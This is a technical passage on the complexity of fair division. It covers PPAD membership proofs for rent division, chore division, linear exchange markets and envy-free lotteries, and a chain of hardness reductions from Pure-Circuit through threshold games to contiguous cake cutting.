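Both proofs rely on Sperner's lemma and on rounding with a linear program. In the circuit proof, the theorem of Etessami and Yannakakis covers these steps for all PL circuits. The cake-cutting proof then needs only a short argument about flows, without a grid, an ε or a bound on denominators.

The circuit proof also covers more kinds of exact problem than the rounding result, which Goldberg and colleagues state only for piecewise-constant densities. It works whenever the agents are hungry and a PL pseudo-circuit can compute their values u_ij(x). These values need not be additive, and a larger piece may be worth less than a smaller one inside it. An agent's value for a piece may also depend on how the rest of the cake is divided.

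Even when exact cuts may be irrational, the grid proof places the approximate problem in PPAD if the valuations are continuous, quick to evaluate, and not too steep. The linear-OPT-gate does not directly handle such valuations if no PL circuit computes them.

### Rent division and miserly tenants

In rent division, n tenants share a house with n rooms and a fixed total rent. If we scale the total to 1, the numbers x₁, …, xₙ can represent the rents of the rooms instead of the lengths of pieces. A solution sets the rents and assigns the rooms so that each tenant prefers their own room at those rents.

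An American Mathematical Society blog post lists the three conditions of Su's existence theorem. First, each tenant finds some room acceptable however the rent is split. Second, a tenant who prefers a room along a convergent sequence of rents still prefers it at the limit. Third, tenants are miserly, meaning they always prefer a free room to one that costs money. The first two conditions hold automatically if continuous functions u_ij(x) describe the preferences.

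The same formulation covers dividing a chore, such as a stretch of road to clean. Each agent must take one interval, and under the miserly condition, the reverse of the hungriness condition, everyone prefers an empty piece to a nonempty one. Su handled this case with a dual version of Sperner's labelling. In the circuit, the division program only has to minimise Σⱼ rⱼxⱼ instead of maximising it.

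For example, suppose two tenants share a rent of 1,200. Tenant 1 wants the cheaper room. Tenant 2 prefers room 1 as long as it costs at most twice as much as room 2. If room 1 costs between 600 and 800, tenant 2 can take it and tenant 1 can take room 2. If room 1 costs 900, both tenants want room 2.

An unclaimed room is too expensive, whereas an unclaimed piece of cake is too small. The old division program would therefore raise the rent of room 1 from 900 to 1,200. Both tenants would then want room 2, which would be free, and the program would leave the rents unchanged, giving a fixed point without a fair assignment. The new program instead lowers the rent of room 1 to 0, where both tenants want room 1, so neither extreme is a fixed point.

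The proof for rent division differs slightly from the one for cakes. At a fixed point, only rooms with the smallest rⱼ can have a positive rent.

1. The smallest rⱼ is 0. Otherwise every room would have space for more flow, some tenant would be sending less than 1, and we could increase the total. All rooms with a positive rent are therefore fully claimed.
2. No room is free. If one were, every tenant would want only free rooms, so no flow would reach the rooms with a positive rent. At least one room has a positive rent, and it would be unclaimed, which contradicts the first step.

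Every room therefore has a positive rent and is fully claimed. The total flow is n, and Hall's theorem gives the assignment as before. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues used this argument to prove that rent division is in PPAD for miserly tenants whose preferences are described by PL circuits. They knew of no earlier complexity result for the problem at this level of generality, even for approximate solutions.

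*Generalized Rental Harmony* (Segal-Halevi, 2022) contrasts miserly tenants with quasilinear ones, who assign each room a value in money and prefer the room with the largest difference between value and rent. A quasilinear tenant who values room 1 at 70 and the other three at 10 prefers room 1 at a rent of 50 even if another room is rent-free, so a reasonable tenant need not be miserly.

The circuit also needs the miserly condition. Suppose two quasilinear tenants share a rent of 1,200, and both value room 1 at 2,000 and room 2 at 0. Even if room 1 costs 1,200 and room 2 is free, both want room 1. Since nobody claims room 2, the division program keeps its rent at 0. These rents are therefore a fixed point, even though the tenant who gets room 2 would envy the other. The only envy-free rents are 1,600 and −400, which lie outside the circuit's domain.

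When tenants have quasilinear preferences and accept negative rents, linear programming duality shows that an envy-free assignment of rooms and rents exists, and a linear program can find the rents in polynomial time. *Generalized Rental Harmony* adapts the Sperner's lemma argument to a wider class of preferences that includes both quasilinear tenants and tenants who always prefer a free room to one with positive rent.

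### Why flipping the signs is not enough

We cannot solve a chore division problem by treating costs as values and dividing the chore like a cake. Although this turns miserly agents into hungry ones, an envy-free division of that cake gives every agent the piece they value most, which is the piece they would least like to have as a chore.

With two agents, we can fix this by swapping the pieces, but with three or more, there may be no assignment of the same pieces that works. Suppose the cake algorithm divides a chore into three pieces with the following costs.

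| | Piece 1 | Piece 2 | Piece 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Agent 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Agent 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

If the pieces are cake, this division is envy-free, because agent 1 can take piece 1, agent 2 piece 2 and agent 3 piece 3. If they are chores, no assignment is envy-free, because agents 1 and 2 both want only piece 3. The cuts have to change, and the cake solution does not show how. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues remark that repairing the division in general would essentially mean rebuilding Su's dual labelling.

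Additive costs raise another difficulty. If part of a chore costs an agent nothing, the agent can like a nonempty piece as much as an empty one, which violates the miserly condition. The corresponding problem does not arise for cakes, because an agent always finds some piece better than an empty one.

Kawase and colleagues solve this by combining the two proofs. They add a small cost of δ times its length to every piece, so that all agents strictly prefer empty pieces, and apply the circuit result to the new costs. In the division it gives, agent i's piece Xᵢ satisfies

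Cᵢ(Xᵢ) + δ|Xᵢ| ≤ Cᵢ(Xⱼ) + δ|Xⱼ|

for every other piece Xⱼ, where Cᵢ is the original cost and |X| is the length of X. Since no length exceeds 1, agent i's envy under the original costs is at most δ. Kawase and colleagues choose δ small enough for the linear program of Goldberg and colleagues, which works for costs as well, to remove the remaining envy. This puts exact contiguous chore division in PPAD for all piecewise-constant costs.

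## Proving membership when fairness comes from prices

The circuit for cake cutting searches for envy-free divisions directly. When the resource consists of divisible goods, such as flour or computing time, we can search for prices instead and use the agents' budgets to ensure fairness. The resulting allocation is also Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other allocation makes some agent better off without making another worse off. The circuit must then represent both the agents' choices and the prices, and the main difficulty is that calculating an agent's spending requires multiplying the two.

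### Equal budgets

Suppose two agents each have one unit of money, and there is one unit of each of two goods. Agent 1 values the goods at 3 and 1, and agent 2 values them at 2 and 1. Let the prices be 4/3 and 2/3. Per unit of money, agent 1 gets a value of 9/4 from good 1 and 3/2 from good 2, so agent 1 buys only good 1 and gets 3/4 of it. Agent 2 gets 3/2 from either good, so is indifferent between them. If agent 2 buys the remaining quarter of good 1 for 1/3 and all of good 2 for 2/3, both agents have spent their budgets and nothing is left over.

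| Bundle | Cost | Value to agent 1 | Value to agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: 3/4 of good 1 | 1 | 9/4 | 3/2 |
| Agent 2: 1/4 of good 1 and all of good 2 | 1 | 7/4 | 3/2 |

Neither agent envies the other. Giving each agent half of both goods would also be envy-free, but the agents would then have values of 2 and 3/2. The equilibrium is better for agent 1 and just as good for agent 2, so the equal split is not Pareto-optimal.

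Hal Varian showed in 1974 that competitive equilibria with equal budgets are always envy-free and Pareto-optimal. No agent envies another because each could have afforded the other's bundle. For Pareto-optimality, suppose some other allocation is at least as good for everyone and better for agent k. At the equilibrium prices, agent k's new bundle must cost more than k's budget, or k would have bought it. Every other agent's new bundle must cost at least that agent's budget, or the agent could have bought it and spent the remaining money on more goods. The new allocation therefore costs more than all the budgets together. But this is impossible, because in equilibrium the budgets add up to the price of all the goods.

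In a Fisher market, agents start with fixed amounts of money. We can turn a Fisher market with equal budgets into an exchange market by giving each of the n agents 1/n of every good to sell, because all agents then have the same income at any prices. A proof of PPAD membership for exchange markets therefore also applies to Fisher markets with equal budgets.

### Gale's substitution

Let pⱼ be the price of good j, xᵢⱼ the amount that agent i buys, uᵢⱼ the value of one unit to agent i, and eᵢⱼ the amount that agent i owns at the start. The total amount of each good is 1. Agent i wants to

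maximise Σⱼ uᵢⱼxᵢⱼ subject to Σⱼ pⱼxᵢⱼ ≤ Σⱼ pⱼeᵢⱼ and xᵢⱼ ≥ 0.

The income on the right-hand side is linear in the prices because the endowments are constants. But the left-hand side multiplies the prices by the unknown quantities, and the linear-OPT-gate does not allow such products.

The usual remedy is to make spending the variable. It goes back to B. Curtis Eaves in 1976, who attributed the idea to David Gale. With qᵢⱼ = pⱼxᵢⱼ, the left-hand side of the budget constraint becomes Σⱼ qᵢⱼ, but the prices move into the objective, which becomes Σⱼ (uᵢⱼ/pⱼ)qᵢⱼ. The gate needs a PL circuit for the gradient, and a PL circuit cannot divide by a price.

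Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues therefore turn the ratios upside down. Their consumption program for agent i is to

minimise Σⱼ (pⱼ/uᵢⱼ)qᵢⱼ subject to Σⱼ qᵢⱼ = Σⱼ pⱼeᵢⱼ and qᵢⱼ ≥ 0,

where j ranges over the goods that agent i values. The gradient now contains only prices divided by constants. Both objectives are optimal exactly when all the money goes to goods with the highest value per unit of money, so the change does not affect what the agent buys. The budget constraint has to be an equality, because otherwise the agent could minimise the objective by spending nothing.

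Once we have a fixed point, the solution map recovers the quantities as xᵢⱼ = qᵢⱼ/pⱼ. It can divide by prices because it is an ordinary algorithm outside the circuit.

### A program for the prices

Some exchange markets have no equilibrium. Suppose agent 1 owns all the bread and half the wine but wants only bread, while agent 2 owns the rest of the wine and wants only wine. If wine has a positive price, agent 1 has more money than all the bread costs and demands more bread than there is. If wine is free, agent 2 demands an unlimited amount of it. *On Computability of Equilibria in Markets with Production* (Garg and Vazirani, 2013) notes that for a slightly richer class of utilities, deciding whether an equilibrium exists is NP-hard.

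Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues therefore assume, as Eaves did, that every good has at least one agent who values it, that every agent owns something, and that no group smaller than the whole market wants only goods that it already owns in full. In the example, agent 1 alone is such a group. No such group can exist if every agent owns an equal share of every good and values at least one good.

Let dⱼ = Σᵢ qᵢⱼ − pⱼ be the excess spending on good j, the difference between what the agents spend on the good and what its whole supply costs. The market clears when every dⱼ is 0. The price program asks for prices that add up to 1 and satisfy

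if dⱼ < d_k, then pⱼ ≤ ρ·p_k, for all goods j and k,

with a lower bound of ρᵐ/m on every price, where m is the number of goods. This feasibility program always has a solution, because its conditions compare entries of a single list.

The constant ρ must be small enough to satisfy two conditions. First, whenever pⱼ ≤ ρ·p_k, every agent who values good j gets more utility per unit of money from good j than from good k. Second, ρ is less than eᵢⱼ/m for every positive endowment eᵢⱼ.

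In the example with two agents, ρ = 0.2 works. Since the prices now add up to 1, each agent's income is 1/2, and the equilibrium prices are 2/3 and 1/3.

| Prices (p₁, p₂) | Agent 1 spends on | Agent 2 spends on | Excess (d₁, d₂) | Condition on the new prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.9) | good 1 | good 1 | (0.9, −0.9) | p₂ ≤ 0.2p₁ |
| (0.5, 0.5) | good 1 | good 1 | (0.5, −0.5) | p₂ ≤ 0.2p₁ |
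| (2/3, 1/3) | good 1 | 1/6 on good 1, 1/3 on good 2 | (0, 0) | none |
| (0.7, 0.3) | good 1 | good 2 | (−0.2, 0.2) | p₁ ≤ 0.2p₂ |
| (0.9, 0.1) | good 2 | good 2 | (−0.9, 0.9) | p₁ ≤ 0.2p₂ |

The price program overcorrects. At (0.7, 0.3), good 1 is only slightly too expensive, but the program cuts its price to at most a fifth of good 2's. Both agents then want only good 1, so the program reverses the prices. Repeated updates would therefore move the prices back and forth forever. The only fixed point has prices (2/3, 1/3). It also determines how agent 2 breaks the tie, because any other split of agent 2's money would leave more excess spending on one good than on the other.

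### Why every fixed point clears the market

At a fixed point, all agents buy optimal bundles because their spending solves the consumption programs. Suppose the market does not clear.

1. The agents spend their whole incomes, which add up to the total price of all the goods. The numbers dⱼ therefore add up to 0, so some are negative and some are positive. Let J be the set of goods with the lowest excess spending, which is negative. By the price program, the price of any good in J is at most ρ times the price of any good outside J.
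2. Some agent owns part of a good k outside J and values a good in J. Otherwise, the owners of the goods outside J would want only goods that they own in full. They would not be the whole market, because somebody values the goods in J, so the assumptions rule out such a group.
3. This agent spends money only on goods in J, because a valued good in J is a better buy than anything outside. The agent's income is at least eᵢₖp_k, which is more than m times the price of any good in J. It is therefore enough to buy all the goods in J.
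4. The total spending on J is thus at least the total price of the goods in J, so they cannot all have negative excess spending. This is a contradiction.

The market therefore clears, and finding an equilibrium of a linear exchange market is in PPAD. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues say that market clearing is the main technical difficulty in their proofs for markets. The optimality of the agents' bundles follows almost directly from the gate.

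### Firms and more general utilities

The same method works with firms. Suppose a firm turns each unit of an input good into c units of an output good. Its revenue from spending s on the input is s·c·p_out/p_in, which a PL circuit cannot compute. But a linear program can choose the firm's spending, up to a limit of L·p_in for some large constant L. The firm spends nothing if production makes a loss, spends L·p_in if it makes a profit, and can choose any amount in between if it breaks even. In all three cases, the revenue equals

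s + L·max(0, c·p_out − p_in),

which needs only PL gates. The formula can be wrong when s is not optimal, but at a fixed point s is always optimal.

Utilities can also be separable piecewise-linear concave (SPLC). The value of a bundle is then the sum of the values of the goods in it, and each further unit of a good is worth at most as much as the one before, with finitely many changes in the rate. For example, the first loaf may be worth 5 and each further loaf may be worth 2. We can treat the first loaf as a separate item on which the agent may spend at most the price of one loaf. The gate can handle this limit because it is linear in the price and appears on the right-hand side of the constraint.

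Requiring goods in fixed proportions can put a market outside PPAD. In an example by Garg and Vazirani, a firm uses two units of good 1 and one unit of good 2 to make each unit of good 3. Three agents each own one unit of good 1 and one unit of good 2. Agent 1 wants only good 1, agent 2 only good 2, and agent 3, who owns the firm, only good 3. If good 1 costs 1 and good 2 costs p, a unit of good 3 costs 2 + p and every agent has an income of 1 + p. Agent 1 buys 1 + p units of good 1, and the firm uses 2(1 + p)/(2 + p) units to satisfy agent 3. These amounts must add up to the 3 units available, which gives p² + 2p − 2 = 0 and hence p = √3 − 1. The only equilibrium is therefore irrational, and no change of variables can express it with PL gates.

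### Lemke's algorithm

Eaves wrote the conditions for an equilibrium as a linear complementarity problem instead of using a circuit. If λᵢ is the lowest price that agent i can pay per unit of value, then for every good j, either agent i spends nothing on j or pⱼ = uᵢⱼλᵢ.

To solve My + v = q with non-negative y and v and y·v = 0, Lemke's algorithm adds the same number t to every entry of q. When t is large, y = 0 and v = q + t is a solution. The algorithm lowers t until some vᵢ reaches 0, and then increases its partner yᵢ. Whenever another variable reaches 0, the algorithm increases that variable's partner. When t reaches 0, the algorithm has solved the original problem and stops.

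Except in degenerate cases, each corner on the path has exactly one pair whose members are both zero. We can leave the corner by increasing either member of that pair, so the corner has two edges, one leading in and one leading out. The path therefore cannot branch or return to an earlier corner. Michael Todd showed in 1976 how to direct the edges using only local information, which links such algorithms to End-of-Line.

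Two problems with a single pair of variables show how the path can reach a solution or run off to infinity:

- For −y + v = −1, the algorithm lowers t to 1, where v = 0. It then increases y, which lowers t further, and stops at y = 1 and t = 0.
- For y + v = −1, the algorithm also lowers t to 1. But increasing y with v = 0 now requires t = 1 + y, so y and t grow forever. This is called ray termination.

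The equation y + v = −1 has no non-negative solution, but in larger problems ray termination can happen even when a solution exists. Eaves ruled it out for linear exchange markets, Jugal Garg, Ruta Mehta, Milind Sohoni and Vijay Vazirani did so for markets with SPLC utilities, and Garg and Vazirani later did so for markets with both SPLC utilities and production. The formulation in *Competitive Allocation of a Mixed Manna* (2020), which treats goods and chores together, does have such rays, as well as a solution that is not an equilibrium, so the proof has to show that the path from the usual starting point avoids both.

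This approach proves that equilibria exist without using a fixed-point theorem. It also shows that the number of equilibria is odd, except in degenerate cases, because the paths pair up all but one of them. The approach also gives a practical algorithm. Garg and Vazirani tested it on random markets with 15 agents, 10 goods and 10 firms, whose functions had 10 linear segments for each good, and it took about 2,850 steps on average.

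### Rounding approximate prices

Vazirani and Yannakakis gave the first membership proof for SPLC markets in 2011 by rounding approximate equilibria to exact ones. Garg and colleagues later applied Lemke's algorithm to these markets. *Non-Separable, Quasiconcave Utilities are Easy* (2010) notes that Vazirani and Yannakakis's result covers both Fisher and exchange markets.

Rounding is difficult because a small change in prices can completely change what an agent buys. In the example, agent 2 is indifferent at the prices (2/3, 1/3). At (0.66, 0.34), agent 2 spends everything on good 1, and total demand for it is about 1.5 units. At (0.67, 0.33), agent 2 spends everything on good 2, and total demand for good 1 falls to about 0.75 units. Both price vectors are within 0.01 of the equilibrium, but neither comes close to clearing the market. Vazirani and Yannakakis needed a series of lemmas to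 force the right purchases. In the circuit proof, the consumption program can return any optimal way of spending, and at the fixed point it returns the one that clears the market.

### Envy-free and Pareto-optimal lotteries

When two agents want the same indivisible item, a coin toss removes envy in expected value. *On the complexity of Pareto-optimal and envy-free lotteries* (Caragiannis, Hansen and Rathi, 2023) studies a general version of this problem. The input lists several ways to divide a set of items into n bundles, together with every agent's value for every bundle. A lottery picks one of these partitions at random and gives each agent one bundle. Richard Cole and Yixin Tao proved in 2021 that there is always a lottery that is both envy-free and Pareto-optimal in expected value.

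Caragiannis and colleagues store only the probability that each agent gets each bundle of each partition, because listing the probability of every allocation would take too much space. For ten agents and five partitions, they store 500 numbers instead of about 18 million.

Their circuit has two parts:

- The welfare program is a linear program that gives every agent i a positive weight wᵢ and maximises the weighted sum of expected values. Any optimal lottery is Pareto-optimal, because an improvement for one agent at nobody's expense would increase the sum.
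- The weight program is a feasibility program for weights that add up to 1. If agent l envies agent h, it requires w_h ≤ ρ·w_l. All weights must be at least ρⁿ/n.

The constant ρ is small enough that an optimal lottery cannot leave agent l envious of agent h if w_h ≤ ρ·w_l. If l were envious, there would be a partition in which l sometimes gets a bundle a and h sometimes gets a bundle b that l prefers to a. Shifting a little probability so that l gets b more often and h gets a more often would help l. Any loss to h would carry too little weight to cancel this gain, so the weighted sum would increase.

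The weight program may have no solution for some lotteries, because agents can envy one another in a cycle. At a fixed point, the lottery is optimal for the welfare program and therefore Pareto-optimal. This rules out a cycle of envy, since giving each agent in it the bundle they envy would help them all. The weight program then has a solution, and the weights at the fixed point satisfy its conditions. If agent l envied agent h, these conditions would make w_h at most ρ·w_l, which would rule out that envy. The lottery is therefore both envy-free and Pareto-optimal, and finding such a lottery is in PPAD.

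The argument for the price program uses the same kind of contradiction as the one for the weight program. If a good had too little demand, the price program would make it so cheap that its demand could not be too low, just as the weight program would give an envied agent so little weight that nobody could envy them.

For example, suppose a single item is worth 2 to agent 1 and 1 to agent 2, so ρ = 1/4. If agent 1 gets the item with probability above 1/2, agent 2 is envious, and w₁ must be at most w₂/4. But the welfare program would then always give the item to agent 2, which is a contradiction. Assuming that agent 2 gets the item with probability above 1/2 also leads to a contradiction. The only fixed point is therefore a fair coin toss with weights 1/3 and 2/3, which give the item a weighted value of 2/3 for both agents.

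Cole and Tao's existence proof also adjusts weights, but with a nonlinear function that a PL circuit cannot compute, so the weight program replaces this step. Caragiannis and colleagues also give a polynomial-time algorithm for any fixed number of agents, and show that it is NP-hard to find a lottery with the highest total value among those that are envy-free and Pareto-optimal.

Tröbst and Vazirani (2024), in *Cardinal-Utility Matching Markets*, give a shorter proof that a rational solution exists in the special case where each of n agents gets one of n goods. Any envy-free and Pareto-optimal lottery maximises a weighted sum of values for some choice of positive weights. The envy-free lotteries form a region defined by linear inequalities, so some corner of the region maximises the same sum over it, and this corner has rational coordinates if the values are rational. Since the original lottery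 also lies in the region, the corner's sum is as high as that of any lottery, envy-free or not, so the corner is Pareto-optimal too. This proves that short answers exist, but it does not place the problem in PPAD, because the weights come from a lottery that we do not yet have and the proof gives no path to it.

### Allocations under size limits

*Existence and Computation of Fair Allocations under Constraints* (Barman, Caragiannis and Shyam, March 2026) extended this method to divisible goods with limits on what each agent can receive. Each good has a size, which may differ between agents, and the total size of agent i's bundle may not exceed a limit Bᵢ. Any leftover goods go to a charity. The fairness condition is feasible envy-freeness, which only requires that agent i value their own bundle at least as much as any part of another bundle, or of the charity's goods, that fits within Bᵢ.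 Ordinary envy-freeness would be too strict, because an agent with no room for anything would envy anyone with a valuable bundle.

Feasible envy-freeness is harder to express than ordinary envy-freeness, which for divisible goods with additive values is a set of linear inequalities. Barman and colleagues give an example with two agents, two goods and a limit of 1 for each agent. Agent 1 values the goods at 2 and 1, and both have size 1 for this agent. Agent 2 values both at 1, and their sizes are 1 and 2. Two allocations are free of feasible envy:

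- agent 1 gets all of good 2, and agent 2 gets half of good 1;
- each agent gets half of good 1.

In the average of these allocations, agent 1 has a quarter of good 1 and half of good 2, while agent 2 still has half of good 1, worth 0.5. Agent 2 has room for agent 1's quarter of good 1 and 0.375 units of good 2, together worth 0.625, so it envies agent 1. A single linear program can describe a set of allocations only if the set contains all such averages.

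The proof again uses a welfare program and a weight program, with the size limits added to the welfare program as linear constraints. A third linear program, one for each pair of agents, computes the value to agent i of the best part of agent h's bundle that fits within Bᵢ. The gate can solve this program because the amounts in agent h's bundle appear only as upper bounds on the right-hand side of the constraints. The weight program uses the resulting value to determine whether agent i envies agent h. Barman and colleagues conclude that a feasibly envy-free and Pareto-optimal allocation always exists, which had been an open question, and that finding one is in PPAD.

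### Membership does not show hardness

Any total search problem that we can solve in polynomial time is in PPAD, because the instance map can output a fixed End-of-Line graph and the solution map can ignore the path end and solve the original problem directly. A membership proof therefore gives only an upper bound on how hard a problem is.

Linear goods markets are below this limit. *Competitive Equilibrium for Linear Chores is CLS-complete* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) lists polynomial-time algorithms for both Fisher and exchange markets with linear utilities. For Fisher markets, Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale found in 1959 that equilibrium allocations maximise Σᵢ Bᵢ log uᵢ(xᵢ), where Bᵢ is now agent i's budget and uᵢ(xᵢ) is the value of agent i's bundle. With equal budgets, this means maximising the product of the agents' values. In the example, if agent 1 gets an amount a of good 1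 and agent 2 gets everything else, the product is 3a(3 − 2a). It is largest at a = 3/4, which gives the equilibrium allocation.

The circuit proofs for linear and SPLC utilities are similar, but the problems seem to differ greatly in difficulty. Chen, Dai and colleagues (2009) proved in *Settling the Complexity of Arrow-Debreu Equilibria in Markets with Additively Separable Utilities* that the SPLC problem for exchange markets is PPAD-complete. *Computational Complexity of the Hylland-Zeckhauser Scheme for One-Sided Matching Markets* (2020) says linear Fisher markets are easy because of weak gross substitutability, which means that raising the price of one good never lowers demand for another. SPLC utilities can violate this property. Suppose an agent with three units of money wants one loaf of bread above all and spends the rest on wine at a price of 1. If the price of bread rises from 1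 to 2, the agent still buys the loaf, and demand for wine falls from two units to one.

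## Proving that a fair division problem is as hard as PPAD

A hardness proof goes in the opposite direction from a membership proof: it turns each input of a PPAD-hard problem into a fair division problem, so that every fair allocation gives back a solution. The main example here is the October 2026 proof by Kawase and colleagues that contiguous envy-free cake cutting is PPAD-hard for additive valuations. It is the last link in a chain of reductions:

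End-of-Line → StrongSperner → Pure-Circuit → threshold games → cake cutting.

### Generalized circuits

End-of-Line is awkward to reduce directly to cake cutting, because its circuits compute with exact bits, while a cut can be anywhere in the cake. Most hardness proofs therefore go through an intermediate problem that combines computation with continuous values. For many years this was the generalized circuit problem, which Chen, Deng and Teng introduced for their theorem on Nash equilibria. Hollender calls it the most widely used tool for proving PPAD-hardness.

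A generalized circuit may contain loops, so we can't always evaluate it gate by gate as we would an ordinary circuit. Each variable has a value between 0 and 1 and is the output of exactly one gate. The gates produce constants, add, subtract, multiply by a constant, compare two values, or apply NOT, AND or OR. The task is to find values that satisfy every gate up to an error of ε. For example, if a gate computes 1 − x and its output is x, the exact solution is x = 1/2. A comparison gate must output roughly 1 if x < y − ε and roughly 0 if x > y + ε, and may output any value from 0 to 1 if x and y are within ε of each other. Without this leeway, a loop through a comparison gate might have no solution.

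Reductions usually lose some accuracy, so hardness for a larger ε is more useful. Chen, Deng and Teng proved hardness when ε shrinks polynomially with the size of the circuit. Aviad Rubinstein later proved it for an extremely small constant ε. Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues (2022), in *Pure-Circuit*, extended this to every constant ε below 0.1. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos (2026), in *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits*, then showed that the problem is PPAD-complete for every constant ε below 1/6 and solvable in polynomial time for every constant ε from 1/6 up. These results require every gate to hold up to ε, whereas the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture concerns the case where a small fraction of the gates may fail.

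### Pure-Circuit

Deligkas and colleagues obtained their bound from a simpler problem, Pure-Circuit, in which each variable is 0, 1 or ⊥. Here ⊥ stands for any value strictly between 0 and 1 and carries no information. The circuit can contain loops, and two kinds of gate are enough to make the problem PPAD-hard.

| Gate | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| NOR | both inputs are 0 | 1 |
| NOR | at least one input is 1 | 0 |
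| NOR | any other combination | anything |
| PURIFY | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| PURIFY | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| PURIFY | ⊥ | at least one of the two outputs is 0 or 1 |

Without PURIFY, setting every variable to ⊥ would satisfy every circuit. PURIFY prevents this because at least one of its outputs must be 0 or 1. For example, suppose v and w are the outputs of a PURIFY gate with input u, and u is the output of a NOR gate with inputs v and w. If u is 0, then v and w are 0 and the NOR gate requires u to be 1. If u is 1, then v and w are 1 and the NOR gate requires u to be 0. So u must be ⊥, and the only solutions set one of v and w to 0 and the other to ⊥.

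The NOR gate must output 0 when one input is 1, even if the other input is ⊥. Deligkas and colleagues call this robustness and show that the problem becomes easy without it. The problem also becomes easy if no gate negates its input, because setting every variable to 1 then solves it.

To prove that Pure-Circuit is PPAD-hard, they reduce from StrongSperner, a relative of Sperner's lemma to which End-of-Line reduces. Its input is a grid of points with d coordinates, each from 1 to M, and a Boolean circuit that gives each point a plus or minus sign for every coordinate. The sign for a coordinate is plus where that coordinate is 1 and minus where it is M. The task is to find a cluster of neighbouring points that has both signs for every coordinate. With d = 2 and M = 10, the Pure-Circuit instance works as follows:

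1. Ten variables store each coordinate as a number of 1s.
2. Trees of PURIFY gates make 600 copies of each variable. A ⊥ in such a tree passes on at most one ⊥, so each of the 20 variables has at most one copy that is ⊥. At least 580 copies of the whole point therefore consist of proper bits.
3. The instance computes the signs for each of the 600 copies, writing plus as 1 and minus as 0. For each coordinate, it then sorts the 600 results, using AND as a minimum and OR as a maximum. Because the gates are robust, any results that are ⊥ end up within a stretch of at most 20 places.
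4. For each coordinate, it selects ten results that are 40 places apart and feeds them back into the ten variables from the first step. At most one of the ten is ⊥.

The copies that consist of proper bits therefore differ by at most 1 in each coordinate. If they all had a plus for some coordinate, the selected results would all be 1 and that coordinate would be 10, where the sign is minus. If they all had a minus, the coordinate would be 1, where the sign is plus. So both signs must appear among these copies for every coordinate, which solves the StrongSperner problem.

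### Threshold games

Christos Papadimitriou and Binghui Peng introduced threshold games to study public goods in networks. The players are the nodes of a directed graph, and each player v chooses a number z_v from 0 to 1. The players with an arrow to v are v's in-neighbours, and we write (Az)_v for the sum of their numbers. Player v wants to choose 1 if this sum is below 1/2 and 0 if it is above 1/2. The earlier game with three players in a circle is an example. In a δ-approximate equilibrium, every player v satisfies

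- z_v ≥ 1 − δ if (Az)_v < 1/2 − δ, and
- z_v ≤ δ if (Az)_v > 1/2 + δ.

Deligkas and colleagues proved that finding a δ-approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete for every constant δ < 1/6, even when nobody has more than two in-neighbours. A polynomial-time algorithm finds one for δ = 1/6, and the same solution works for every larger δ because the conditions become weaker.

A player w with two in-neighbours u and v acts as a NOR gate if we read numbers up to δ as 0 and numbers from 1 − δ as 1. When both inputs are 0, their sum is at most 2δ. This bound is below 1/2 − δ, the threshold under which w must choose 1, exactly when δ < 1/6. To build a PURIFY gate, we let player b copy u through two negations and let the first output copy b in the same way. If the first output is ⊥, then b and u must both be within δ of 1/2. Their sum is then at least 1 − 2δ, which is more than 1/2 + δ, so a NOR gate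 with inputs u and b outputs 0. The second output negates this, so it is 1.

The algorithm for δ = 1/6 assigns 1/6 to every player with at least two in-neighbours. No player gets less than 1/6, so the numbers of those in-neighbours sum to at least 1/3, which equals 1/2 − δ, and the player does not have to choose a high number. Every other player has at most one in-neighbour. Where these other players form a cycle, the algorithm assigns 1/2 to each player on it. It then works outwards, setting each remaining player's number after its in-neighbour's number is set.

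Pure-Circuit also gives hardness results for fairness through prices. *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues, 2026) uses it to prove that finding a competitive equilibrium with equal budgets is PPAD-hard, even if each agent's value for a good grows linearly up to a cap. The result still holds if supply and demand may differ by a constant fraction below 1/9.

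### Turning a game into a cake

Earlier hardness proofs for contiguous cake cutting relied on non-additive preferences. Xiaotie Deng, Qi Qi and Amin Saberi let an agent's opinion of a piece depend on how the rest of the cake is cut, as did Gao and colleagues. *Envy-Free Cake-Cutting for Four Agents* (Hollender and Rubinstein, 2023) gave each interval a fixed value but allowed an agent to value a piece less than a smaller piece inside it. Additive valuations leave much less room to encode a computation. The solution map must also work for every nearly envy-free division, whichever agent gets which piece.

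Kawase and colleagues start from a threshold game with s players, each with at most two in-neighbours, and represent each player's number by the position of one cut. The cake-cutting instance has N = 32(s + 1)² agents, and its cake has N slots of length B = 40N. For three players, this gives 512 agents and slots of length 20,480. The cake has length L = NB, and the reduction rescales it to [0, 1] at the end.

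Every agent's density is 1 everywhere except on two or three short intervals, where it is 2. These intervals have a total length of 6, so an agent values any piece at its length plus at most 6. In a nearly envy-free division, no piece can be much more than 6 longer than another, or the agent with the shortest piece would envy the agent with the longest. So the j-th cut is within 7N of the end of the j-th slot, and the j-th piece contains the middle half of the j-th slot.

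Player v's cut is the one after piece a_v, where a_v = 32(s + 1)v. Let J_v be an interval of length 1 whose centre is 6 to the left of the end of slot a_v. The number z_v is the length of the part of J_v to the left of the cut. If the cut is at distance t to the right of the slot's end, with t negative when it is to the left, then

z_v = clip(t + 13/2), where clip(y) = min(1, max(0, y)).

So far, we know the lengths of the pieces only to within about 6. The reduction has to control them far more precisely to link z_v to the numbers of v's in-neighbours.

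### Why all prices are nearly equal

Kawase and colleagues do this by giving each piece a price, which appears only in the proof. They also arrange the numbers 1 to N in a single cycle, in a different order from the slots along the cake. Agent i has one bonus in the middle of slot i and another in the middle of slot π(i), where π(i) is the number after i in the cycle.

We first leave out the intervals J_v and suppose both bonuses have length 3. Let Uᵢ(Pⱼ) be agent i's value for the j-th piece, and let the price qⱼ be the length of that piece. For agent i, value minus price is then 3 for pieces i and π(i) and 0 for all others. Suppose agent i receives piece σ(i) and nobody's envy exceeds η.

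1. Since value minus price is at most 3, the price q_σ(i) is at least Uᵢ(P_σ(i)) − 3.
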